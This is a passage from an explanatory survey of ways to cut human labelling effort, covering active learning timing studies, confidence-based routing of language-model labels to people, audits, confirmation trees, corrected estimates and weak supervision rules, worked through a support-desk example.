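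Two studies from 2008 gave reasons to measure time. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, used a model of how long annotators take to label the parts of speech in English text. By that model, selection cut the hours needed to reach 96.5 per cent accuracy by 77 per cent compared with random choice. Settles, Craven and Friedland studied real annotation times in the same year. They showed that the time a label takes varies with both the item and the annotator, according to *How well does active learning actually work?* (Baldridge and Palmer, 2009). Taking this time into account could improve selection, but it was still difficult to learn to predict.

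In a working project, Baldridge and Palmer timed two people labelling the grammatical role of each morpheme, the smallest meaningful unit of a word, in texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One was an expert on the language, and the other was an experienced field linguist who was new to it. Each worked under six conditions. The clauses were chosen in one of three ways (in their original order, at random or by uncertainty), and the classifier either suggested labels or did not. In each of 56 rounds, they labelled ten clauses under every condition, and the software recorded the time for each.

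In the initial simulations, uncertainty sampling reduced errors by 7.9 per cent compared with random choice when labelling effort was measured in clauses. The reduction was only 4.6 per cent when effort was measured in morphemes, because uncertainty sampling tends to pick longer clauses.

For the real annotators, Baldridge and Palmer compared average error over the first 12,500 seconds of labelling, about three and a half hours. The table shows how much uncertainty sampling changed errors compared with random choice over the same time.

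| Annotator | Without suggested labels | With suggested labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 5.8% fewer errors | 4.5% fewer errors |
| Non-expert | 6.6% fewer errors | 9.1% more errors |

Selection therefore helped in three of the four cases, even with time as the measure. The exception probably arose because uncertainty sampling picks the clauses on which the classifier's suggestions are least reliable, and someone new to the language is less able to spot a bad suggestion. Baldridge and Palmer conclude that the non-expert did best with random clauses and suggestions. On these figures, though, uncertainty sampling without suggestions did about as well for him. It reduced errors by 19.2 per cent compared with unaided work in the original order, while random clauses with suggestions reduced them by 18.6 per cent.

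Measuring by time also changed how the two annotators compared. The non-expert's best condition looked better than the expert's per morpheme, but the expert was clearly ahead per hour because she averaged 4.1 seconds per morpheme and he averaged 8.0. The experiment is old, and some of these differences may be personal because it had only one annotator at each level of expertise. It is still unusual in timing real annotators under every condition.

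### Waiting and testing

The desk's 200 minutes leave out two drawbacks of selection. The first is waiting for the classifier to retrain. Gonsior and colleagues excluded any combination that needed more than five minutes per round, reasoning informally that annotators will wait about as long as a coffee break. If the desk labels its 600 messages in 12 batches of 50, there are 11 pauses, which could add 55 minutes at five minutes each. A simple classifier on fixed embeddings, like the one Rauch and colleagues used, can avoid most of this waiting because the system computes the embeddings only once. Staff could also label the next batch while a slower model retrains, but the system would then have chosen that batch without the latest labels.

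Testing is the second source of extra time. With random training data, the desk can use cross-validation: train on most of the labelled messages, test on the rest, and repeat with a different part held back each time. This gives a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on new messages. With selected data the estimate can be badly off, so the desk has to label a separate random set of test messages. Labelling 200 of them at 12 seconds each takes another 40 minutes. With the pauses included, selection takes 295 minutes in total, against 200 for random choice.

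Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how far off the estimates can be in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*. Their Amazon study covers the first minutes or hours of a project, when an expert is finding out whether a classifier is feasible. A simulated user labelled customer reviews in batches of ten, up to 200, for four yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a review was about a book. They repeated each simulation 100 times.

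Uncertainty sampling produced the best classifiers on the three harder tasks. For book reviews, a typical run reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for random choice. On the fourth task, telling whether the reviewer had a verified purchase, 10 or 20 labels were enough to nearly reach the best possible score, so selection could improve the result only slightly.

But on three of the four tasks, the cross-validated estimate after 200 labels was more than 0.1 too low. An expert who saw that estimate might give up on a classifier that already worked. On the fourth task, finding reviews of films and television, the estimate was too high throughout.

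One remedy is to choose two of the ten reviews in each batch at random and test only on those. This made the estimates less biased but more erratic, because they were based on fewer reviews. Labelling a test set first gives steadier estimates, but the expert has to label for a while before seeing any results. If the expert's idea of the classes changes, the test labels become out of date.

Film and television reviews made up only 6.5 per cent of the data, so a random batch of ten had about an even chance of containing none. Uncertainty sampling can't begin until the classifier has examples of both classes. Levonian and colleagues therefore had the simulated user start with a keyword search, using queries written by five data scientists, such as "Oscar" and "IMDB", and continue until it had labelled two positive examples. The search greatly improved the classifiers for film and television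 but made little difference on the other tasks. Even with the search, only uncertainty sampling reached a reasonable F1 score for the rare class.

The simulated user made no mistakes and took no time, so the study can't show how much time any of this saves. If urgent messages are rare at the support desk, the results suggest searching for "outage" or "can't log in" before the first batch.

### Choosing the annotator as well as the item

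Baldridge and Palmer suggest that coping with differences between annotators may matter more than devising better selection methods. Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell had proposed a way to handle such differences in 2008, called proactive learning. The system has several annotators instead of a single oracle, and they may be wrong, may not answer and may charge different prices. It chooses an item and an annotator together, looking for the pairs with the most expected benefit within a fixed budget.

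A simple version scores each annotator on each kind of item. It subtracts the chance that an answer is wrong from the chance that it is right, multiplies the result by the chance of getting an answer, and divides by the price. This assumes a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good. Suppose the desk can ask a trainee for 1 unit per message or a busy engineer for 4, and pays for their time whether or not they answer.

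| Annotator and message | Chance of an answer | Chance the answer is right | Price | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee, billing question | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Engineer, billing question | 0.60 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Trainee, outage report | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Engineer, outage report | 0.60 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.14 |

The trainee should label the billing questions, and the engineer should label the outage reports. To decide which message to ask about next, the system multiplies each score by the label's value to the classifier. If a label for an outage report is worth five times as much as one for a billing question, sending the report to the engineer scores 0.72, almost as high as sending the billing question to the trainee.

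But the desk doesn't know these probabilities at the start. It can estimate them by giving each person messages with known answers, which also takes time.

Totakura and colleagues tested methods of this kind on their crowd workers' labels, which include mistakes and refusals. They ranked the workers by accuracy on 500 texts with known answers and set prices per label from 1 for the least accurate worker to 10 for the most accurate. Each round had a budget of 100, enough for 100 labels from the cheapest worker or ten from the most expensive. The labels used for the ranking did not count towards the budget.

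Methods that chose both the text and the worker tended to beat those that chose only the text and assigned a worker at random, but on the news items none of them beat a random choice of both by a statistically significant margin. Looking for the single best worker for each text was risky, as one method that did this was among the best on news and the worst on film plots. Methods that could ask several workers about the same text generally did better and came first on the consumer complaints and the film plots.

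On the news items, accuracy hardly rose after the first 500 labels, whichever method chose the items. When Totakura and colleagues started one of the methods with 50 or 100 labels instead, accuracy did rise. They conclude that a system also needs a rule for when to stop asking, since labels collected after that point may not improve accuracy and noisy ones can lower it.

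## What remains for people when a language model labels first?

So far, the support desk's staff have supplied all of its labels. A language model can instead label all 10,000 messages from a written description of the three classes, without any training examples. At the rate Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2, about a tenth of a US cent per comment, this would cost the desk around $10. The desk can then save its staff for the messages that the model probably got wrong:

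1. The language model labels every message.
2. The system estimates the model's confidence in each label.
3. Labels above a confidence threshold stand, and people label the other messages.
4. The desk combines the two sets of labels.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of dividing the work. It resembles uncertainty sampling, but a label in active learning is useful if it improves the classifier's predictions for other items, while a label here only has to be right for its own message. The pasted server log that made a poor question for active learning is therefore a good item to send to a person here.

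Suppose the model labels 8,000 messages with high confidence and gets 96 per cent of them right. It labels the other 2,000 with low confidence and gets 70 per cent right. People get 90 per cent of those 2,000 right.

| Messages | Errors if the model labels everything | Errors if people label the doubtful part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 confident | 320 | 320 |
| 2,000 doubtful | 600 | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 920 | 520 |

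The 2,000 human labels remove 400 errors. If they were spread at random over all the messages, they would remove only about 80, assuming that people are no better than the model on the messages it labels confidently. The model's 320 confident errors are still there because nobody looks at them, as with confident mistakes in active learning, and they now make up more than 60 per cent of the remaining errors.

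*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok uses this kind of routing to label videos that may break its rules. The model estimates the probability that a video breaks a given rule. The system accepts the model's label if that probability is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and people label the videos in between. Chen and colleagues define the saving as the largest share of videos that the model can label without overall quality falling below that of human labelling.

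The saving was 27 per cent for sexually suggestive videos, 52 per cent for clickbait and 85 per cent for misleading promotions. In an experiment on the sexually suggestive videos, the best pair of thresholds would have saved 38 per cent, so tuning on test data may overstate what a team gets in practice. Human labels for those videos, the standard to match, had an F1 score of only 0.73.

### Three ways to estimate confidence

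A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A system that restricts the model to the permitted labels can use these to get the probability of each label. If a label has several tokens, the system multiplies their probabilities. For example, if "very" has a probability of 0.6 and "positive" has a probability of 0.9 after it, "very positive" gets 0.54. Longer labels tend to score lower because more numbers below 1 are multiplied together, so some methods adjust for length.

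Another way is to ask the model how confident it is. A third is to collect answers from repeated runs, different prompts or different models and count how many agree.

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared these approaches on 11 models and five datasets with 3 to 151 classes. It measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Scoring the labels by token probabilities gave 0.74 to 0.77 on average. Stated confidence and agreement among ten runs of the same model gave 0.57 to 0.66.

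Confidence stated on a five-step scale, from "not at all" to "completely" confident, was the best calibrated, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which messages to send to a person, because it is the same for every message.

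Developers often can't choose how to measure a model's confidence. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models through commercial interfaces that returned no usable token probabilities, so they asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its label. The table shows median results for four of the models on 15 tasks, such as detecting misinformation or politeness. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

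| Model | Calibration error | Items with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy on those items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

A threshold of 0.9 would therefore send about four fifths of the items to people when Fable 5.1 labels first. With Luna, it would send them about one in seven and let many wrong labels through.

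A confidence threshold that works for one task can also fail on another. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each class instead of text. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev labelled 78 per cent of the items with a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38 per cent of those labels were right, against a base rate of 37 per cent for the task. They had expected Jev to be less well calibrated on Indian English dialect, but it was best calibrated on that task. They recommend checking confidence against a small human-labelled set for each new concept.

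Agreement is also an imperfect check because a model can make the same mistake every time. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people put hard science and mathematics questions to models of the GPT-4.1 family 50 times each. On 77 per cent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of its runs, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. A smaller check suggested that GPT and Claude models share some of their wrong answers. These questions are much harder than sorting messages and the models are no longer current, so the desk can expect fewer errors. But a model that misreads the definition of "urgent" will misread it on every run. Chen and colleagues also noticed at TikTok that a second or third model often repeated the first one's label.

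### Auditing the confident labels

The desk can again look for confident mistakes by checking a random sample, this time 400 of the 8,000 confident messages. It should find about 16 errors. Correcting them only reduces the total from 520 to 504, but the desk can also use the sample to estimate that the error rate is between 2 and 6 per cent, or roughly 160 to 480 errors among the 8,000. If it found 60 errors instead, the desk would know that its threshold was far too low.

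The errors may also have something in common. Suppose ten of the 16 are outage reports that mention a free trial. The desk can search for similar messages or rewrite the model's instructions, and might fix about 200 of the 320 errors that way.

Auditors make mistakes too. An auditor who mislabels 3 per cent of easy messages would dispute about 12 of the model's correct labels, nearly as many as the real errors in the sample. A second person should therefore check each disagreement before the desk counts it as the model's error.

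A small audit can make labels look more accurate than they are. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a project on clinical trial documents, reviewers checked the 40 items with the lowest confidence and agreed with the language model on 35. They also checked a random 24 of the other items and agreed with the model on all of them. If 12 per cent of the other items had been wrong, a sample of 24 would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors. At TikTok, quality checkers sample automatically accepted labels at the same rate as labels from people.

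Audits matter even more if the desk uses the machine labels to train a smaller classifier. When Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on human labels, the classifiers made 2 to 14 per cent of their errors with confidence above 0.9. With labels from GPT-5.2, the share was 11 to 30 per cent. A system that sends only low-confidence predictions to people would therefore miss a larger share of the errors made by classifiers trained on machine labels.

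### A second person only when the first disagrees

People make the other 200 errors in the example. The desk could have several people label each doubtful message and take a majority vote, but most of the extra labels would only confirm the first.

A cheaper method is the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, developed for yes-or-no decisions. One person and the machine decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the machine is right. If their errors are independent:

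- Accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh
- People needed per item = 1 + h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)

The three terms for accuracy cover the three ways to reach the right answer: the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, or only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it.

If the desk only had to decide whether each doubtful message was urgent, h would be 0.9 and m 0.7. The tree would be right 93.6 per cent of the time, using 1.34 people per message. Errors on the 2,000 doubtful messages would fall from 200 to 128, but people would have to provide 680 more labels. If people instead labelled 680 random confident messages, they would find only about 27 errors. A vote among three people, in which the third decides only if the first two disagree, would be right 97.2 per cent of the time but would need 2.18 people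 per message. The tree matches or beats the vote only when the machine is at least as accurate as a person, which it isn't on these messages.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining answers from six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. It was more accurate than the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. Under the formula, the tree can beat both the machine and the vote only if the machine and the people are similarly accurate and tend to make different mistakes. Berger and colleagues cite accountability and trust as reasons to keep people involved. On accuracy alone, people should review only the items on which they do better than the machine.

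TikTok's system combines the tree with its thresholds. A person labels each doubtful video, and a second person joins only if the first disagrees with the model. The first person should decide without seeing the model's label, because annotators tend to adopt suggested labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports this effect among 410 annotators.

### Correcting a total instead of the labels

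Sometimes the desk only needs to know what share of its 10,000 messages are urgent, and not every label has to be correct. Suppose the model labels 1,500 of them urgent, or 15 per cent. People can label a sample, count how many urgent messages the model missed and how many others it wrongly labelled urgent, and use the difference to correct the total.

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) use the model's stated confidence to choose which items people label. An item's chance of going to a person is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it. For a yes-or-no label, the expected squared error is the chance that the label is wrong. If the model mislabels 30 per cent of the messages it is unsure about and 4 per cent of those it is confident about, a message from the first group should be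 about 2.7 times as likely to go to a person as one from the second.

The desk could approximate this by sampling one in ten of the doubtful messages and one in 25 of the confident ones:

| | Doubtful | Confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages that people label | 200 | 320 |
| Urgent messages the model missed | 36 | 8 |
| Messages the model wrongly called urgent | 24 | 4 |
| Net number missed | 12 | 4 |
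| Messages that each one stands for | 10 | 25 |
| Correction | +120 | +100 |

The corrected total is 1,720, or 17.2 per cent. More than half of the human labels went to messages the model had labelled confidently, which ordinary routing would have skipped. Without those labels, the desk would have missed almost half of the correction.

In general, the estimate is the average over all n items of λM + (H − λM)s/π. M is the machine's label, 1 for urgent and 0 otherwise, and H is the person's. π is the chance that the item goes to a person, and s is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. λ sets how much weight the machine's labels get. It was 1 in the example, and at 0 the machine's labels drop out of the formula. Gligorić and colleagues choose the λ that minimises the expected error, so using poor machine labels shouldn't make the estimate worse than leaving them out. Misleading confidence scores can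 still make the estimate less accurate, because they can produce a worse sample than random choice would.

They tested the method with GPT-4o on politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias. It needed at least 25 per cent fewer human labels than an equally precise estimate based only on human labels. Using machine labels without correction was risky. In one test, news headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern according to GPT-4o's labels, but less likely according to the human labels. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people more on this dataset than on any of the others. High agreement on individual items therefore doesn't rule out a wrong conclusion, since a few errors can all push an estimate in the same direction.

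### Checking labels that people have already given

Language models can also help find mistakes in existing human labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 2024) looked for errors in four datasets that record whether one text is consistent with the facts in another. They gave each of four language models four different prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities. Whenever the label with the higher average probability differed from the stored one, two of the researchers examined the item without seeing either label.

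The models' labels differed from 18 to 39 per cent of the stored labels, depending on the dataset. The researchers concluded that 6 to 21 per cent of the stored labels were wrong, so the models were right in a little under half of the disagreements. When the models' confidence was above 95 per cent, they were right more than two thirds of the time, so a team with little expert time can start with those items. Adding more models and prompts made the group better at finding errors, so agreement among varied sources is of some use.

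GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73 to 83 per cent with the corrected labels. Some of that rise may come from the method, because the researchers checked only the items on which the models disagreed with the stored label. Where the models and the original annotators had made the same mistake, the models' answer still counted as correct. The true share of wrong labels may therefore be higher than the researchers found.

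### Is active learning obsolete?

If a language model can label a whole dataset for a few dollars, there may be no need to choose carefully which items people label. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, by Julia Romberg and colleagues, reports a winter 2024–25 survey of 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 138 who had ever been short of labelled data, 94 per cent agreed that the shortage was still a limiting factor, and 80 per cent agreed that many problems would still require training on labelled examples. Only 30 per cent thought that generating artificial training data was a workable solution for their own tasks. For 28 of 33 recent active learning projects with human annotators, the respondent said they would use the method again.

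The survey probably overstates support for active learning, because the researchers emailed about 600 people who had written papers on the subject. It also recorded opinions about models that are now almost two years out of date.

Experiments have since become more favourable to language models. *DALL* (2026) cites an earlier study in which small models trained by active learning outperformed GPT-3.5's labels after experts had labelled only a few items. Hakimi and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.2 on their set of comments about immigration. For three of their four language encoders, training on 24,774 machine labels, which cost $28, gave better results than training on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. For those three, training on the machine labels also beat active learning with 530 human labels by 0.048 to 0.068 in F1 score.

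That result depended on whether the researchers asked one question or two. When a single question covered the whole definition, GPT-5.2 labelled 30 per cent of the comments hostile. The share fell to 22 per cent, the same as in the human-labelled test set, when they asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. They had introduced the two questions for their human annotators, who had rarely agreed when given only one.

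*Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) keeps the active learning loop but replaces the annotator with a group of small language models. The reported results are comparable to those with human labels.

Other tests show that human labels are still valuable for training. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, the best language model for each task scored below a 2023 classifier trained on human labels in nine of the 17 comparable tasks. On the empathy task, the language model scored 31 out of 100 and the classifier scored 72. The gap may be partly because the classifier was trained on examples of how annotators apply a definition, while the language models had only the written instructions. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 matched the most common human label on 71 per cent of sentences that people had sorted into fact, opinion or a mixture, and most of the disagreements were about opinions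 and mixtures.

TikTok got its best results by combining a classifier trained on human labels with a language model that could consult examples and guidelines. For sexually suggestive videos, the classifier alone had an F1 score of 0.62 and the language model alone scored 0.77. Using the classifier first and the language model for uncertain cases raised the score to 0.81.

If a language model is about as accurate as the support desk's staff, it makes little sense to pay them to label training examples chosen by active learning. If "urgent" depends on contracts and habits that nobody has written down, human labels may still train a better classifier. In that case, having staff label the examples the classifier is least sure about could help, although the gains over random choice are often small. Either way, people need to label the desk's random test set.

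## Can a person check a learned rule instead of labelling items?

A person can label hundreds of items at once by approving a rule, but this makes sense only if people can tell good rules from bad ones, which much of the research assumes.

### Query-by-Browsing

*Query by Browsing* (Dix and Patrick, 1994) describes a prototype for searching a database without writing a query. The user scrolls through the records, ticking some that they want and crossing some that they don't. The system builds a decision tree that separates the ticked records from the crossed ones, then turns the tree into a query, such as "department = Accounts and salary > 15000". It shows the query as text and highlights every record it selects.

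The user can accept the query, reject it, or ignore it and carry on marking records. A button labelled "Yes but ..." lets the user say that the query selects too many or too few records.

Dix and Patrick show both the text of a query and the records it selects because users can spot mistakes in one that they would miss in the other. In one of their examples, a bank has six customers, and the user ticks the two who are over their overdraft limit and more than £100 in debt. These two are also the only customers with the title "Mr". The query "title = Mr" therefore highlights exactly the right records, and the user has to read it to see that it is wrong. The records help when the text is confusing, as it often is with double negatives ("all employees except those where the department is Accounts and the manager is not Thomas"), because the user can see what the query does by glancing at a few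 highlighted rows.

Rejecting a query was awkward because the system couldn't learn from a "no" what was wrong with it. The prototype just never showed that query again. But its algorithm always built the same tree from the same examples, so it could go a long time without offering a new query if the examples the user added happened to fit the rejected one. Dix and Patrick suggest leaving the wrong selection highlighted, to prompt the user to mark a record that the query gets wrong, and adding some randomness to the algorithm so that it finds a different tree.

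If only the salary threshold is wrong, changing the number is easier than finding records that would make the system change it. The 1994 paper only proposes this kind of editing, and notes that the system would have to avoid overwriting the user's changes the next time it learns. Dix and colleagues describe a later version that let users edit parts of a rule, including thresholds.

### From rules to training labels

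A database query has to select exactly the right records. Rules for sorting text are rarely exact, so newer systems collect many imperfect ones and use them to label training data, an approach called weak supervision. At the support desk it would work like this:

1. The system generates candidate rules.
2. It ranks them by coverage (how many messages a rule applies to) and expected precision (the share of those messages that it labels correctly).
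3. It shows an employee each rule with a few messages that the rule matches.
4. The employee accepts, rejects or edits the rule, or answers "unsure".
5. The system combines the accepted rules into one label for each message they cover, and trains a classifier on the result.

The classifier can then label messages that no rule covers, because it also learns from the other words in the messages.

The simplest way to generate candidate rules is to fill in a template, such as "if the message contains [word], then [class]", with every reasonably common word. Employees can also write rules themselves, but they tend to run out of ideas after the first few. *Nemo* (Hsieh, Zhang and Ratner, 2022) helps by choosing which examples people see while they write, and by reusing those examples when the system learns from the rules. Together, the two changes improved on the usual approach by an average of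 20 per cent. A language model can also write candidates. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) gives the model labelled sentences and prompts it for rules with at most ten keywords or regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text of a given form.

For the ranking, Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, derive a score for tasks with two classes. If a rule has precision a and covers a share c of the items, the score is (2a − 1)c. Multiplied by the number of items, this is simply the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones. Here are three possible rules for urgent messages:

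| If the message contains | Messages covered | Precision | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "down", and the sender has a paid account | 400 | 0.90 | 320 |
| "today" | 1,500 | 0.55 | 150 |
| "data loss" | 60 | 0.98 | 58 |

The rule about "today" outranks the one about "data loss" even though it produces 675 wrong labels. To keep out rules that are barely better than chance, Boecking and colleagues also require an estimated precision above 0.7.

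But the desk doesn't know these precisions and has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose an employee checks ten random messages out of the 400 that match the rule about "down" and finds that nine are urgent. The obvious estimate is that the rule mislabels 40 messages. A 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, shows how rough that estimate is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

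Here p is 0.9, n is 10 and z is 1.96, so the precision could be from about 0.60 to 0.98. The rule could be mislabelling as few as 7 of the 400 messages or as many as 160. If the employee checked 100 messages and found 90 right, that range would narrow to between 22 and 70 messages. At 12 seconds per message, checking 100 would take 20 minutes instead of the two minutes needed for 10, while labelling all 400 would take 80 minutes.

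The sample of matches has to be random, since the ten most recent might all come from one outage. Even a random sample of matches doesn't show how many urgent messages the rule misses.

Rules often overlap, so the system needs a way to settle conflicts. "The renewal page is down and I can't extend my subscription" might match the urgent rule "down", which has a precision of 0.9, and two non-urgent rules, "renewal" and "subscription", which each have a precision of 0.7. A majority vote would label the message non-urgent. A common alternative gives each rule a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is its precision. "Down" then has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.85 each, so urgent wins by 0.50, and the probability that the message is urgent is 0.62. This calculation assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the rules make independent mistakes. "Renewal" and "subscription"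 probably appear in many of the same messages, so it may count much of the same evidence twice.

Boecking and colleagues estimate the weights from how often the rules agree with one another, without any labelled messages. A rule that keeps contradicting the rest gets a low weight, but several rules that share a mistake can raise each other's weights. *DALL*, in which users define rules without writing code, uses a simpler method that gives priority to longer rules and, among rules of the same length, to newer ones.

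### Does checking rules beat labelling items?

Boecking and colleagues tested rule checking with nine people who had a background in computer science. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews on Amazon and on IMDB, a film site. Each rule paired a single word with a class, such as "masterpiece" with positive. Participants said whether they expected each rule to do better than chance. They could look at four random reviews containing the word, but they were told to consider the rule alone first.

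The system learned from the verdicts which rules to show next. It used a committee of 50 small neural networks to predict whether a person would accept a rule, based on which reviews the rule covered. In this experiment, it showed the rules most likely to be accepted and used only accepted rules to make the training labels. Another version also uses rules that nobody has seen if their estimated precision is above a threshold. It asks about rules whose precision is uncertain and close to that threshold, much as Zhao and Jun's method asks about pairs of answers whose order is still unclear.

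After about 100 verdicts, the classifiers were about as good as those trained with a simulated user who knew each rule's true precision. To match the result of 200 verdicts, uncertainty sampling needed about 600 labelled reviews from Amazon and more than 1,000 from IMDB. The verdicts were also quicker:

| | Average time per rule | Average time per review | Time for 200 rules | Time for enough reviews to match |
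| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 8.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds | 28 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| IMDB | 6.0 seconds | 24.3 seconds | 20 minutes | more than 6 hours 40 minutes |

The last two columns show the average times multiplied by the number of answers. They probably understate the advantage of rules, because the labels for uncertainty sampling came from a simulated annotator who made no mistakes. Real participants mislabelled about 2 per cent of the Amazon reviews and 9 per cent of the IMDB ones.

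Reviews are well suited to rule checking because so many words express an opinion by themselves. With photographs, a "rule" was a group of similar images that would all get the same label. Participants judged these groups well, but took 8.8 seconds per group, compared with 4.1 seconds to label a single image.

The system in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) asks about both items and rules. It asks for an item's label, then looks for rules that give the same label to that item and to at least 100 unlabelled ones. In one example, a news story about the Indian prime minister is labelled "world", and the system proposes three rules for that class. The simulated expert accepts the rules based on the phrase "prime minister" and the topic "politics" but rejects the one based on the word "international", which also appears in business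 news.

A rule can combine up to three conditions, some of which don't depend on the exact words of the text. For restaurant reviews, a small language model fills in the blank in "Overall, the experience is ...", and a rule can use the answer "terrible" as a sign of a negative review. A review that says "I won't go back" can therefore match the rule without containing any obviously negative word.

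On six text datasets, each starting with 20 labelled items per class, the average F1 scores after 100 questions were:

| Questions | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| 100 items, best active learning method | 0.761 |
| Rules only | 0.782 |
| 50 items and 50 rules | 0.828 |

With only ten questions, the mixed method scored 0.762. Asking about more than one rule per item added little. Boecking and colleagues' method, which asks only about single-word rules, scored about 0.75 in this comparison, slightly below active learning, so its large advantage in their own experiments doesn't carry over to every set-up. Karamanolakis and colleagues represented the texts with a pretrained language model, which may already capture much of the information that single-word rules would give a classifier.

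They also calculated how much effort a rule question could take before the mixed method lost its advantage. The break-even point ranged from the effort of two item labels, for sorting questions by type, to nine, for restaurant reviews, with an average of about five. Boecking and colleagues' participants judged words faster than reviews, and took about twice as long to judge a group of images as to label one image. At those speeds, rules would usually be worth asking about, though rules with three conditions probably take longer to judge than single words.

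All the answers in this study came from a simulated expert, which accepted a rule if it was right on more than a set share of the items it covered. The expert calculated that share from the hidden labels of all those items, so it had far more information than a real employee who has looked at ten messages.

Karamanolakis and colleagues also analysed rules that experts had written for the same six datasets. On all of them, the rules' precision predicted the final classifier's performance better than their coverage did. On YouTube comments, some sets of rules with F1 scores of 0.2 or less trained classifiers that scored 0.8 or more, probably because the rules covered few comments but labelled them correctly. For the support desk, this is a reason to prefer "data loss" to "today", even though "today" comes first in the table of rules.

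### Answering with a mistake

In Query-by-Browsing, users could help the system by marking a record that the rejected query got wrong. Learning theory has a formal version of this exchange, the equivalence query, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. The learner proposes a complete hypothesis, such as a rule that decides for every message whether it is urgent. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a case that the hypothesis gets wrong. (A membership query, from the same theory, asks for the label of a single item that the learner may have made up.)

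If the desk's learner proposes the rule about "down", an employee might reply with a counterexample, such as "I'd like to pay down my balance" from a customer with a paid account. The learner can then discard that rule and every other candidate that would label the message urgent, even if the employee doesn't explain why it isn't.

*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) shows how quickly this can work when the teacher picks each counterexample at random from the proposed rule's mistakes. The learner starts with a list of N candidate rules, one of which is right. It finds the label that most candidates give each message, then proposes the candidate that agrees most often with these majority labels. At least half the time, the counterexample's true label differs from the majority label, which eliminates at least half of the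 candidates. Each counterexample therefore eliminates at least a quarter of the candidates on average, and the learner finds the right rule after an average of at most log₄⸝₃ N counterexamples, which is about 24 for a thousand candidates and 48 for a million.

The employee has the harder job. If the rule mislabels 40 of its 400 matches, an employee who reads them in random order will reach the first mistake after about ten messages on average, or about 80 if the rule mislabels only four. Urgent messages that the rule misses are among the other 9,600, so the employee would have to read all 10,000 to confirm that the rule is right. Bhatia also analyses a more realistic version, which accepts a hypothesis once its error rate is low enough. If an employee finds no errors in 59 random messages, the desk can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

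The theory also assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. But there may be no short rule for "urgent", and then enough counterexamples would eliminate every candidate. Weak supervision avoids this problem by keeping rules that are only mostly right.

### Rules written by language models

A language model can write far more varied rules than a template can, and the rules usually look sensible. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses one to write regular expressions that find personal information in court decisions. After each round, the software tests the rules on labelled passages that the language model hasn't seen. It keeps a revision only if either F1 on those passages doesn't fall or precision improves.

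They compared the results with and without this test. The figures are F1 scores:

| How the language model wrote the rules | Dates, quantities and codes | Names, places and other information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one pass | 0.742 | 0.074 |
| With revisions after seeing its failures | 0.632 | 0.382 |
| With revisions that had to pass the test | 0.835 | 0.444 |

Without the test, the revisions made the rules for dates, quantities and codes worse, because they fitted the particular failures the language model had seen. Labelled items are therefore still necessary when a language model writes the rules, but mainly for testing those rules.

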